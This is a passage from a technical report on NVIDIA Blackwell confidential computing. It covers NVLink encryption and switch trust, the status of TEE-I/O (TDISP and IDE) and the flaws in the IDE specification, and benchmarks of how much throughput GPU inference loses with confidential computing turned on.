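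Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with CC mode on and 3.7 with it off. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to NVLink encryption, but this is doubtful. They also found that the CPU takes 15.7 microseconds to submit one piece of work to a GPU in CC mode, compared with 3.45 outside it, because the command channel between them is encrypted. These times are close to the write times, so if the CPU submitted each test write separately, most of the extra 11 microseconds probably came from the command channel. Encryption hardware built to keep up with a fast link should add far less.

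For a model split over several GPUs, with 160 exchanges per token, an extra 11 microseconds per exchange would add about 1.8 milliseconds to every token. If the delay comes from submitting the work, software can avoid most of it by submitting many operations together, but it could not remove a delay in the link itself.

Even so, encryption slows NVLink traffic much less than it slows CPU–GPU traffic. The 510 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured over encrypted NVLink is about 45 times as fast as the encrypted route between the CPU and the GPU for a single CUDA context, and 13 to 15 times as fast as the best they achieved on that route with many processes at once. They exaggerate when they describe the difference as two orders of magnitude.

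### Operations the switches can no longer do

NVSwitch chips normally support multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers a copy to several others. In step 3 of the all-reduce above, each GPU sends the same 4 KB to three others, so multicast would reduce what it sends from 12 KB to 4 KB. With eight GPUs, one transmission would replace seven. Programs can also use the multicast functions to have the switch add up numbers from several GPUs on the way.

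Asad and Grunseid report that CC mode blocks multicast on Blackwell, so programs that use multicast need another method. One affected routine, from the FlashInfer library, combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it. A patched version does the same work without multicast, so the model still runs. However, the GPUs have to send more data themselves, and Blackwell encrypts each copy.

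Nvidia's 2026 speed comparison may understate how much speed customers lose by turning on CC mode if they normally use symmetric memory, an option that speeds up exchanges between GPUs and can use multicast. Nvidia left this option off when it ran the model without CC mode as a baseline.

The ban on multicast is weak evidence about where the encryption ends. Encryption that runs from GPU to GPU would explain the ban, because a switch can't add up numbers it can't decrypt, and GPUs with different keys can't all decrypt the same copy. But Nvidia's August 2025 release notes also list the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, where the links carry unencrypted data, so Nvidia may have blocked multicast for some other reason.

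### Who controls the switches

In Protected PCIe, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the finished version of the mode. A customer with a Blackwell partition gets less evidence. Yin and Wang found that the customer can verify the confidential VM, the GPUs and their CC mode, and can see whether the links are healthy. The customer cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the partition, how the host configured it, or what the switches' routing tables contain. A healthy link shows that the customer's GPUs can communicate, but not where else their traffic might go.

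Nvidia's 2026 documentation gives no sign that this has changed. Its post on inference speed describes attestation evidence as a report from the GPU combined with measurements from the CPU and does not mention the switches or Fabric Manager.

Suppose a dishonest host rents two GPUs to a customer, keeps two others in the same server for itself, and changes the routing tables so that the customer's traffic reaches the host's GPUs. If the customer's VM distributes the keys and the customer's GPUs encrypt the traffic end to end, the host receives only ciphertext. The rerouting still interrupts the customer's work, but the host could already do that by cutting the power.

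The host could gain much more under other designs. If Fabric Manager decided which GPUs receive a key, a modified version could add one of the host's GPUs to the customer's group and read everything sent to it. If the switches decrypted and re-encrypted traffic, a false route might deliver readable data to the host's GPU. Nvidia has published nothing that suggests Blackwell works in either way or that rules it out.

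GPUs on the same fabric can request data directly from each other's memory, so a host could also connect its own GPU to the customer's and try to send such requests. If Blackwell authenticates NVLink messages, the customer's GPU would reject these requests because the host's GPU does not have the key. Encryption alone would protect less, because the receiving GPU might decrypt a forged message into nonsense and still act on it.

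The host may also be able to study traffic patterns without attaching a probe. According to the Fabric Manager guide, monitoring programs collect data through the same management device that controls the switches. If these programs record how much traffic each link carries, the host could use the figures to estimate the length of prompts and answers. Nvidia does not explain whether CC mode limits this monitoring. In Protected PCIe, the host hands the switches to the VM, so the host should not be able to monitor traffic this way.

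For now, the separation between customers depends on software that the host runs. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, a document about larger systems that span a whole rack, describes a similar arrangement. Each link belongs to one customer and each GPU to one partition at a time, but the software that controls the switches sets up and enforces this isolation. (Nvidia promotes the coming Vera Rubin NVL72 for confidential computing across a rack. On HGX B200 and B300 servers, NVLink connects only the eight GPUs in one machine.)

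Yin and Wang propose moving Fabric Manager into a separate VM that customers can attest. Part of this already exists in a setup for ordinary cloud servers described in OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AE)*, where a small service VM controls the switches and customers' VMs can access only their GPUs. But the host can tamper with an ordinary VM, so the service VM would need to be confidential, and customers would need known-good measurements to compare it with. The host would also have to lose its other access to the switches, because the management device on Blackwell boards can reset the switches and turn links on and off.

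Yin and Wang also suggest signing the routing state. If the signature came from a key inside the switch, a customer could check that every route from their GPUs leads only to their other GPUs. A dishonest host could still change the routes after a startup check, so the switch would have to lock its tables while the VM is running or report every change. In the longer term, Yin and Wang hope that a method like TDISP, the PCIe standard for admitting a device into a confidential VM, will also cover the fabric.

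Nvidia could settle part of the question without new software by publishing how Blackwell creates and distributes NVLink keys, and where the encryption ends. If only the customer's VM and GPUs hold the keys and every message carries an authentication tag, a host that controls the switches can do little more than interrupt the service and study traffic patterns. Until Nvidia publishes those details, a developer with valuable weights can reduce the risk by renting all eight GPUs, so that the host has no other GPU on the fabric to misdirect traffic to.

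## What is TEE-I/O, and is Blackwell using it yet?

TEE-I/O lets a GPU read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. Nvidia markets Blackwell as the first TEE-I/O capable GPU, but Blackwell servers still used bounce buffers in independent tests published in May and June 2026.

Both routes encrypt the data that crosses PCIe, so TEE-I/O would do little to make model weights more secret. It would mainly make transfers faster and allow some uses of the GPU that CC mode currently blocks.

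TEE-I/O relies on two additions to the PCIe standard. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) sets the rules for assigning a device to a confidential VM, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the link between the device and the CPU. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes TDISP as an optional extension that took almost two years to develop. TDISP works with SR-IOV, which makes one physical device appear as several, so its rules apply to each "interface" of a device separately. Nvidia assigns whole GPUs to confidential VMs, so the interface is the GPU. Intel's version of TEE-I/O is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

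### How a GPU joins a confidential VM

Under TDISP, an interface is always in one of four states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host can change the GPU's settings, so the VM should not send it secrets. |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The settings must stay as they are while the VM inspects them. The GPU can't reach private memory yet. |
| RUN | The VM has accepted the GPU, which can now reach private memory. |
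| ERROR | A locked setting changed or a security check failed. The GPU stops its trusted traffic and must keep the VM's data hidden. |

A GPU goes through the first three states as follows:

1. **The GPU proves its identity.** Trusted code on the CPU's side opens an SPDM session with the GPU and collects its certificates and firmware measurements. On Intel this code belongs to TDX, and on AMD it runs on a separate security processor. The host carries the messages but can't forge them.
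2. **The two sides set the link keys.** They exchange the IDE keys over the SPDM session and load them into encryption hardware at each end of the link. The host never sees these keys.
3. **The trusted code locks the GPU.** The GPU moves from CONFIG_UNLOCKED to CONFIG_LOCKED and returns a fresh random number. If the host now changes a protected setting, such as the addresses at which the GPU's registers appear, the GPU goes into ERROR.
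4. **The VM accepts the GPU.** The VM checks the certificates, the measurements and a report of the locked settings. If it accepts them, the trusted code sends a start request containing the random number from step 3, and the GPU enters RUN.
5. **The GPU reads private memory.** It marks each packet of trusted traffic. The CPU lets a marked packet into private memory only if the packet arrives over the correct encrypted stream and the VM has accepted the GPU.

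The random number stops the host from changing settings while the VM checks the report. If the host unlocks the GPU, changes a setting and locks it again, the GPU issues a new random number at the second lock, so a start request with the old number fails.

When the VM finishes, the trusted code stops the interface and the GPU returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The GPU has to clear the VM's data before the host regains control.

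The bounce-buffer design also includes checks of the GPU's identity and settings, but the driver inside the VM performs most of them. TEE-I/O requires the CPU to enforce the results, which is why so many parts of the server have to support it.

### What IDE encrypts

IDE uses AES-GCM, the same cipher as the bounce-buffer route, but runs it in hardware in the PCIe ports. The sending port encrypts the data in each packet just before it leaves, and the receiving port checks and decrypts it.

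By default, IDE leaves packet headers readable, which contain the packet's type, length and destination address. The authentication tag covers the header, so an attacker can't change it unnoticed, and an optional setting encrypts part of it. Someone with a probe on the link can still see when data moves and how much.

IDE keeps separate message counters for writes, requests such as reads, and replies. PCIe sometimes lets one kind of packet overtake another to keep traffic from getting stuck, so with a single counter, normal reordering would look like an attack.

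Large GPU servers often have a PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPUs. If IDE encrypts each hop separately, the switch handles readable data. IDE can also encrypt the whole path from CPU to GPU, so the switch uses readable headers to deliver packets whose contents it can't decrypt. TEE-I/O needs this whole-path encryption so that the switch doesn't have to be trusted.

### Sending one gigabyte by each route

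Suppose a confidential VM needs to send 1 GB of weights to its GPU. With a bounce buffer, software on a CPU core reads the weights, encrypts them and writes the ciphertext into shared memory. A copy engine on the GPU then reads it from there.

The software has to do this in pieces. Asad and Grunseid traced transfers out of a B200 and found that each call to the cipher handled about 517 KB, so 1 GB takes about 1,900 calls.

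With TEE-I/O, the copy engine requests the weights from their original location in private memory. The CPU's PCIe port encrypts each outgoing packet, and the GPU's port decrypts it. The software only has to tell the copy engine where the weights are.

| For 1 GB from VM to GPU | Bounce buffer | TEE-I/O |
|---|---|---|
| Extra copies in CPU memory | 1 | 0 |
| Total reads and writes of CPU memory | 3 GB | 1 GB |
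| Encryption | Software on a CPU core | Hardware in the CPU's port |
| Decryption | GPU copy engine | Hardware in the GPU's port |

The 3 GB comes from reading the weights, writing the ciphertext and reading it back, although the CPU's cache may handle some of this. Each route encrypts and decrypts the data once to cross PCIe. TEE-I/O saves time by removing the extra copy and the software encryption.

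TEE-I/O could in principle run at close to the normal speed of PCIe. In Yin and Wang's B300 tests, the bounce-buffer route reached about a fifth of that speed for a single CUDA context. IDE's 12-byte authentication tags use some of the link's bandwidth, adding almost 5% to a packet with 256 bytes of data. If the hardware supports it, up to eight packets can share one tag, which reduces the overhead to less than 1%. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the direct route is faster than bounce buffers, but they give no measurements.

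### Which servers qualify

The GPU and the CPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The server also needs compatible firmware and drivers, and operating systems that can set up the connection.

*Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* (AnandP, 2025) announced support for TDX Connect in many Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, two years after Intel first described the technology. Not all of these processors are covered, so buyers need to check the exact model. Older Xeons don't support TDX Connect, so Nvidia's own DGX B200 server, which has fifth-generation Xeons, can't use it even though its GPUs are Blackwell.

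AnandP expected the host software and devices to be ready later in 2025, which was too optimistic. In a December 2025 security advisory, Intel (2025) said the first production release of TDX Connect was still to come, expected with version 2.1 of the TDX Module, the trusted software that manages TDX on the CPU. An operator with the right processor therefore still has to wait for that version.

AMD introduced SEV-TIO with its EPYC 9005 processors. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025), a notice about flaws in IDE, lists the same series as possibly affected. This is consistent with these processors supporting IDE, since the flaws wouldn't affect a processor without it.

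Linux is adding TEE-I/O support in stages. Version 6.19, from February 2026, added a common framework for authenticating PCIe devices and encrypting their links. AMD's SEV-TIO was the first technology to use it. The developers left Intel's version and the later TDISP steps, including the VM's acceptance of the device, for subsequent releases. A data center may not have to wait for the standard kernel, because a vendor can supply a modified one. Nvidia's supported setup for Intel hosts in August 2025 already relied on a modified kernel for TDX.

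The whole chain looks like this:

| Part | What it has to do | Known status |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Support TDISP and IDE | Blackwell does, according to Nvidia |
| CPU | Encrypt the link and control access to private memory | Many Xeon 6 processors; EPYC 9005 |
| CPU firmware | Authenticate, lock and start the GPU | Intel planned production support for TDX Module 2.1 |
| PCIe switch, if present | Pass encrypted packets through | Depends on the server |
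| Host kernel and hypervisor | Request the encrypted link and assign the GPU | Linux 6.19 can set up the link on AMD |
| Guest kernel | Check the GPU and accept it | Not part of Linux 6.19 |
| Nvidia driver and GPU firmware | Use private memory instead of a bounce buffer | Not in use in the tests of May and June 2026 |

Software updates can fix most of these gaps. An unsuitable CPU or switch is a bigger problem, because the operator has to replace hardware.

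### Whether Blackwell uses TEE-I/O

Nvidia's August 2025 white paper is inconsistent about whether Blackwell can use TDISP/IDE yet. In their descriptions of Blackwell's single-GPU and multi-GPU modes, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption "can be achieved through TDISP/IDE" with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Near the end, they write that B100 and B200 systems can use this method "in the future".

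The second description matches what customers could use. In its release notes from that month, Nvidia listed single-GPU mode for the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 "with a Bounce Buffer" and offered no direct alternative. AnandP likewise announced only that Nvidia "plans to support TEE-IO" on Blackwell.

In May 2026, Yin and Wang published results from two Xeon 6 servers, one with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and the other with B300s. Both servers still used bounce buffers. Yin and Wang left TEE-I/O for future work and presented their software fixes as the best option until it ships.

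The most direct evidence comes from a June 2026 paper by Asad and Grunseid. They monitored the encryption software on the CPU while a B200 sent 8.25 GiB of data to the VM, and recorded calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB. Under TEE-I/O, the PCIe ports would have done this work, leaving the CPU's software almost nothing to decrypt. They write that TDISP depends on hardware and driver support "not yet shipping on this stack".

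Their server was otherwise quite current, with Xeon 6767P processors, Linux kernel 7.0.9 and Nvidia driver 595. But it ran version 2.0.14 of Intel's TDX software, and Intel expected production support for TDX Connect in 2.1. If Intel kept to that plan, the CPU's software alone would have ruled out TEE-I/O. The test therefore doesn't show whether Nvidia had finished its part.

Both teams tested Intel servers, so their results don't cover Blackwell with AMD's SEV-TIO. Cloud providers may also have private prototypes. In AnandP's announcement, a Microsoft executive said TDX Connect support for future Azure confidential VMs was in early development.

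Nvidia's phrase "TEE-I/O capable" therefore describes what the chip should be able to do once the rest of the server supports it. Neither independent team tested that capability. A company buying Blackwell servers today should assume it will use bounce buffers. If it wants the option of moving to TEE-I/O later, it should ask the seller about the CPU model and PCIe switches.

### What direct access would make possible

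The biggest change would probably be for jobs that span several servers. CC mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs and network cards (GPUDirect RDMA), so data sent to another server has to go through the CPUs at both ends, over the slow encrypted route between CPU and GPU.

If the GPU and the network card both supported TDISP, the same confidential VM could accept both devices. Asad and Grunseid expect that the two devices could then transfer data directly to each other inside the protected system. This would help with training on many servers and with models too large for one server. It would also help companies that process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate the answers on another, because they need to move each conversation's working data, called the KV cache, quickly between the groups.

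The network card would handle unencrypted data, so the customer would have to trust its firmware as well as the GPU's. IDE also protects only the PCIe link, so the card would have to encrypt the data again before sending it to another server. Encrypting it on the CPU instead would bring back the detour through the CPU.

TEE-I/O could also simplify single-server software. Programs could pin private memory for the GPU to read, which CC mode currently doesn't allow. Yin and Wang found that programs can avoid much of the bounce buffer's overhead by scheduling their transfers differently. They expect these changes to become optional once a direct route exists.

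TEE-I/O might also close the small leak that Gu and colleagues found in the H100's command queues. The driver could keep these queues in private memory, where the host can't read or change them, but Nvidia would have to redesign that part of the driver.

Several weaknesses would remain even with TEE-I/O, which doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory, let customers verify the NVSwitch routing tables, or stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the approved inference software.

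Direct access also creates a new risk. In the bounce-buffer design, the CPU lets the GPU reach only shared memory, which Nertney and Mandakolathur point out prevents a malicious GPU from compromising the VM. TEE-I/O removes that restriction once the VM accepts the GPU. An attacker who found a serious flaw in the GPU's firmware might then be able to read the VM's private memory, including any keys stored there. The VM could reduce this risk by limiting which parts of its memory the GPU can reach, if the platform supports such limits. It also becomes more important to check the GPU's firmware version during attestation.

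### Flaws in the IDE standard

Three flaws that Intel employees found in the IDE specification became public on December 9, 2025. Because of these flaws, a manufacturer could follow the standard correctly and still build a vulnerable product.

- **Forbidden IDE Reordering:** a receiving port may fail to notice that someone has changed the order of packets. For example, a GPU might write a result to memory and then report that it has finished. If an attacker delays the write until after the report, the program reads old data.
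- **Completion Timeout Redirection:** each read request carries a number, and the reply carries the same number. If a request times out and the sender reuses its number, a late reply to the old request can pass as the answer to the new one.
- **Delayed Posted Redirection:** when a device moves from one VM to another, writes from the first VM's session may still be in transit. Without a proper flush or a change of keys, the receiver may accept them as part of the new session.

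These flaws mainly threaten data integrity, although AMD warns that the second and third could also expose data to the wrong security context. None of them reveals the encryption key or breaks AES-GCM. An attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025).

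Intel and AMD both list a severity score of 1.8 out of 10 for each flaw. The score is low partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the machine. This requirement is less reassuring in confidential computing, which treats the operator as a potential attacker, because the operator already has those privileges. But the attacks are also complex, and Intel rates their direct impact on confidentiality and integrity as low.

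PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, drafted a correction to how IDE handles reordering and planned to include it in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the specification. Manufacturers can also apply it to older PCIe 5 systems. The CERT Coordination Center expected firmware and hardware updates to follow and advised users to install the firmware their suppliers provide.

Intel at first responded mostly with written guidance. It also recommended TDX Module 2.1 as an extra defense against Delayed Posted Redirection, so customers could get that protection in the first production release of TDX Connect. When AMD published its notice, it had no fix and was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG. Neither company announced a replacement chip. If the reordering check needs new circuits, the Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 processors already in servers will have to rely on workarounds.

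Nvidia told the CERT Coordination Center that the flaws don't affect its products, but the published entry gives no reason. Even if Blackwell's end of the link is sound, the CPU's end may be vulnerable. Customers using bounce buffers don't depend on IDE, so these flaws don't weaken the protection of their weights today.

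## How much did the performance cost fall?

On a Blackwell GPU, CC mode can reduce a model's speed by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half, depending mostly on the software that runs the model. The slowdown has shrunk since Blackwell came out, almost entirely because of changes to that software. Blackwell servers still use bounce buffers, so data travels between the CPU and GPU by the same slow route as on Hopper.

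Most of the tests measured serving, in which a trained model answers requests. A program called a serving engine collects requests from many users and runs the model on them together. The usual measure is throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second for all users combined. A 10% throughput loss means the server produces 90 tokens in CC mode in the time it would otherwise produce 100.

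Companies with a stake in the results ran most of the tests. Nvidia sells the GPUs. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both firms have a commercial interest in confidential computing, and low losses help them sell it. Large losses that disappear after expert tuning also help advertise a company's tuning skills.

### What Nvidia measured

Nvidia promises "nearly identical throughput" in CC mode in its technical brief on Blackwell. The brief gives no measurements to support this, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services, and ran their own tests on Hopper and Blackwell.

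NVIDIA published measurements in its 2026 post on inference speed, which puts performance in CC mode at "up to 98%" of normal. It ran Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 GPUs with a serving engine called SGLang. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long. CC mode reduced throughput as follows:

| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
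|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss was 4.9% with the shorter prompts and 2.8% with the longer ones. "Up to 98%" describes the better results, but the worst result, 92.5%, matters more to a company working out how many GPUs to buy.

The setup also favored CC mode. Nvidia patched SGLang to work better with CC mode and ran the baseline without symmetric memory. Nvidia doesn't say whether the baseline VM still ran under Intel's TDX. If it did, the comparison leaves out any slowdown from the CPU's own protections. Nvidia also measured how long users wait for the first token, but its table doesn't include the results.

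Asad and Grunseid tested the same model on eight B200s, also with patched SGLang. With 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, throughput fell by 8.3%, compared with 1.0% in Nvidia's test. In their test, the model's answers were only 256 tokens long, and a feature that lets the CPU and GPU work at the same time was switched off. Nvidia's figures are believable for its own setup, but moderate changes to the workload can make the loss several times larger.

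### What Hopper customers lost

The standard Hopper results come from Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. Several of the researchers, including both first-named ones, worked at Phala. They ran three models on an H100 and an H200 with version 0.5.4 of vLLM, another popular serving engine. With one request at a time, the losses were:

| Model | H100 | H200 |
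|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | about 0% | 2.3% |

With many requests at once, the losses ranged from about zero to 7.6%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less. On the H100, CC mode added about 0.6 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model takes almost twice as long to produce a token, so a similar delay is a smaller share of the total.

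The near-zero loss for the largest model may not hold in faster setups. The researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each to fit it on one GPU, but the software they used was so slow that the H100 needed about 400 milliseconds per token. The GPU can read the compressed weights, about 35 GB, from its memory in about 9 milliseconds. An extra 0.6 milliseconds per token is a loss of only 0.15% at 400 milliseconds per token, but it would be 3% at 20 milliseconds.

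The academic paper *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results, with performance losses of 4–8% on H100s. The losses shrank with longer prompts and with more requests processed together.

More recent tests on Hopper found larger losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared an H100 rented from Google Cloud with and without confidential computing. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B when confidential computing was on. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the speed with confidential computing on instead of the speed with it off.

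The reported wait for the first token also rose by 22–28%, but this mostly reflects a longer queue. In the Mistral test, requests arrived at ten per second, but the H100 could finish only about one and a half per second, so requests piled up and the average wait passed four and a half minutes. A slower GPU builds up a longer queue, so the result doesn't show how much longer a user would wait on a server with enough capacity.

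In a second test, which is more useful for planning, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress and raised that number step by step. In CC mode, Qwen3-30B reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. Without CC mode, throughput kept rising until 40 requests were in progress, when it reached 1.01 per second. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with CC mode on and 2.9 seconds with it off, because only the server in CC mode had reached its limit. The researchers suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then testing the actual workload. They did no low-level profiling, so they can't say what caused the losses.

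### The route between CPU and GPU

Blackwell did almost nothing for the speed of bulk transfers. Yin and Wang measured nearly the same speed on both generations. They tested an H200 alongside their Blackwell servers to find out whether the bottleneck was new:

| Transfers by one CUDA context | CC off | CC on |
|---|---|---|
| H200, CPU to GPU | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
| H200, GPU to CPU | 55.1 GB/s | 10.4 GB/s |
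| B300, CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| B300, GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s |

The RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card, reached 11.5 to 11.7 GB per second. The three GPUs are quite different but run at about the same speed, which suggests that the limit is outside their compute hardware.

Part of the limit is the CPU's encryption software. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, because the secure session between the CPU and GPU runs on a single thread. One core could encrypt about 13.9 GB per second, and actual transfers reached about 10. Adding threads slowed transfers to the GPU, which fell to 5.4 GB per second with 16 threads.

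Yin and Wang increased throughput by opening several CUDA contexts, each with its own secure channels. On the RTX PRO 6000, going from one context to 24 raised total throughput from about 5 to 35 GB per second in one test. On the B300, the best result with many processes was 34 GB per second to the GPU and 40 GB per second back.

The usual advice to pin memory also no longer speeds up transfers in CC mode. Verma and Drean found that pinned transfers to a B300 dropped from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11 in CC mode. Transfers from ordinary memory, which are normally slower, dropped only from 19.2 to 15.0, so they were now faster than pinned transfers. Verma and Drean suspect that Nvidia hasn't optimized pinned transfers for CC mode.

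Calculations on the GPU run at almost the same speed with CC mode on. Yin and Wang's B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. A test of the GPU's memory ran 9% slower, which they don't explain. CC mode might not be the cause, because the memory isn't encrypted and they ran the test only once.

Once a model is loaded, generating text moves only a few kilobytes between the CPU and GPU for each token, so bandwidth hardly matters. The large losses come from how often the CPU and GPU communicate and whether one has to wait for the other.

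### How serving engines lose their overlap

A serving engine generates text in steps, each usually producing one token for every request in progress. At the end of a step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens to the CPU, which prepares the next step. Newer engines use asynchronous scheduling to keep the GPU from sitting idle between steps, which means the CPU starts preparing the next step while the current one is still running.

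This only works if the CPU can start a copy and move on to other work. In CC mode, the copy has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the CPU thread that started it is blocked until the copy finishes. The scheduler can't launch the next step until then, so the GPU runs out of work. This delay recurs at every step, even if the copy is tiny.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on a single B200. With SGLang as shipped, CC mode reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 34–39%. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74% without CC mode. They also ran Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose design prevents this kind of overlap even without CC mode. With no overlap to lose, its throughput fell by only 1.7–2.8%.

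Yin and Wang made a cleaner comparison by switching asynchronous scheduling on and off for the same model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, in vLLM:

| GPU and scheduling | CC off (tokens/s) | CC on (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, asynchronous | 3,497 | 3,106 | 11.2% |
| H200, synchronous | 3,174 | 3,133 | 1.3% |
| B300, asynchronous | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| B300, synchronous | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |

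Without CC mode, asynchronous scheduling makes both GPUs about 10% faster. In CC mode, it doesn't help the H200 and it slows the B300. Turning it off with a single command-line option raises the B300's throughput by 16%. The B300 in CC mode is still 9% slower than a server without CC mode that uses asynchronous scheduling, because it loses the benefit of overlapping work.

The H200 rows may also explain why recent Hopper losses are larger than those Zhu and colleagues found in 2024. As engines got better at overlapping work, normal servers sped up more than confidential ones, so the percentage loss would have grown even on the same chip.

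### Patches that restore the overlap

The better fix is to move the copy to a separate worker thread. The copy still blocks that thread, but the scheduler can keep running. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, which matched a server without CC mode.

The reported remaining loss on one patched GPU is under 1%. In the main test, with up to 32 requests, throughput loss ranged from −0.2% to 0.6% compared with normal, where a negative loss means that random variation was larger than the effect. Ten other combinations of prompt and answer length had a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%. However, the patched test used a 72-billion-parameter model, while the earlier 34–39% loss was measured on an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model would have lost less even without the patch, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the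 patch's effect, and the time per token is better evidence of it.

The patched engines include other changes too. Engines often time several versions of a routine at startup and keep the fastest. CUDA's timers are unreliable in CC mode, so an engine may keep a slow version. Nvidia's patch reads a clock on the GPU instead.

Yin and Wang wrote a worker-thread patch of about 30 lines for vLLM. They claim that it recovers "up to 92%" of the gap on a B300 with 512 requests at once, but their own figures contradict this:

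| B300, 512 requests at once | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| CC off | 6,020 |
| CC on, unpatched | 5,026 |
| CC on, patched | 5,518 |

CC mode reduced throughput by 994 tokens per second, and the patch recovered 492, about half. The 92% figure is the patched speed as a share of normal speed. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a summary of the research, correctly describes the patched speed as within 8.3% of normal. With 128 requests, the patch recovered only about 31% of the lost throughput.

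### How much the loss varies between jobs

Without these patches, Yin and Wang found losses on the B300 ranging from about 1% to 28%:

| Job on the B300 | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B with about one request per second | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, mixture of experts | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B, mixture of experts | 27.6% |

The first server was idle much of the time, so the delays had little effect on its total output. Yin and Wang think the mixture-of-experts models lost the most because choosing experts adds small transfers between the CPU and GPU. Even with synchronous scheduling, the Qwen mixture-of-experts model lost about 5%.

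Moving conversations in and out of GPU memory causes a different slowdown. When a server runs short of GPU memory, it can store a conversation's KV cache on the CPU side and fetch it back later. On the B300, fetching it raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching to synchronous scheduling cut the wait to 413 milliseconds, because the large transfer no longer competed with the scheduler's small ones.

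Splitting a model over several GPUs adds overhead from NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on patched SGLang. With 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, CC mode reduced performance by about 1.5% on four B200s and 3% on eight. They ran this test five times in each mode, and repeated the full set for eight GPUs, so these are the most dependable Blackwell figures. Four GPUs delivered 94% as much output as eight, so using eight for this model would waste most of the extra hardware, with or without encryption.

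The performance loss is larger for short answers. It rose to 14.4% when Asad and Grunseid cut the answers to 256 tokens on eight GPUs. The GPUs exchange far more data while processing a prompt than while generating each token of the answer, so the overhead from the prompt takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

The loss also depends on how the model is split across GPUs. With the attention layers split across GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, each attention calculation ran on one GPU, and the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. These were different models, but the opposite trends are consistent with encrypted traffic between GPUs causing much of the loss.

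Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a large model, on eight B300s with ordinary vLLM, an engine that nobody has adapted for CC mode. With one short request at a time, the gap between tokens more than doubled and the server ran at about half its normal speed. With 32 long requests, it ran at 70%. On TensorRT-LLM, an engine that Nvidia has optimized for CC mode, they saw the delay per token grow by as little as 1%.

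Speculative decoding normally saves time by predicting several tokens ahead and having the model check them together, but it requires more communication between the CPU and GPU. In the same study, it raised the CC mode overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### What causes the delay

The two main Blackwell studies disagree about which communication causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to kernel launches. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. The CPU must submit a command to start each one, and submitting it takes about 12 microseconds longer in CC mode.

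An engine can avoid most launches with a CUDA graph, which records a series of launches once and replays it with one command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a model with about 181 launches per step. CC mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent every launch separately, but only 4% longer when one graph contained them all.

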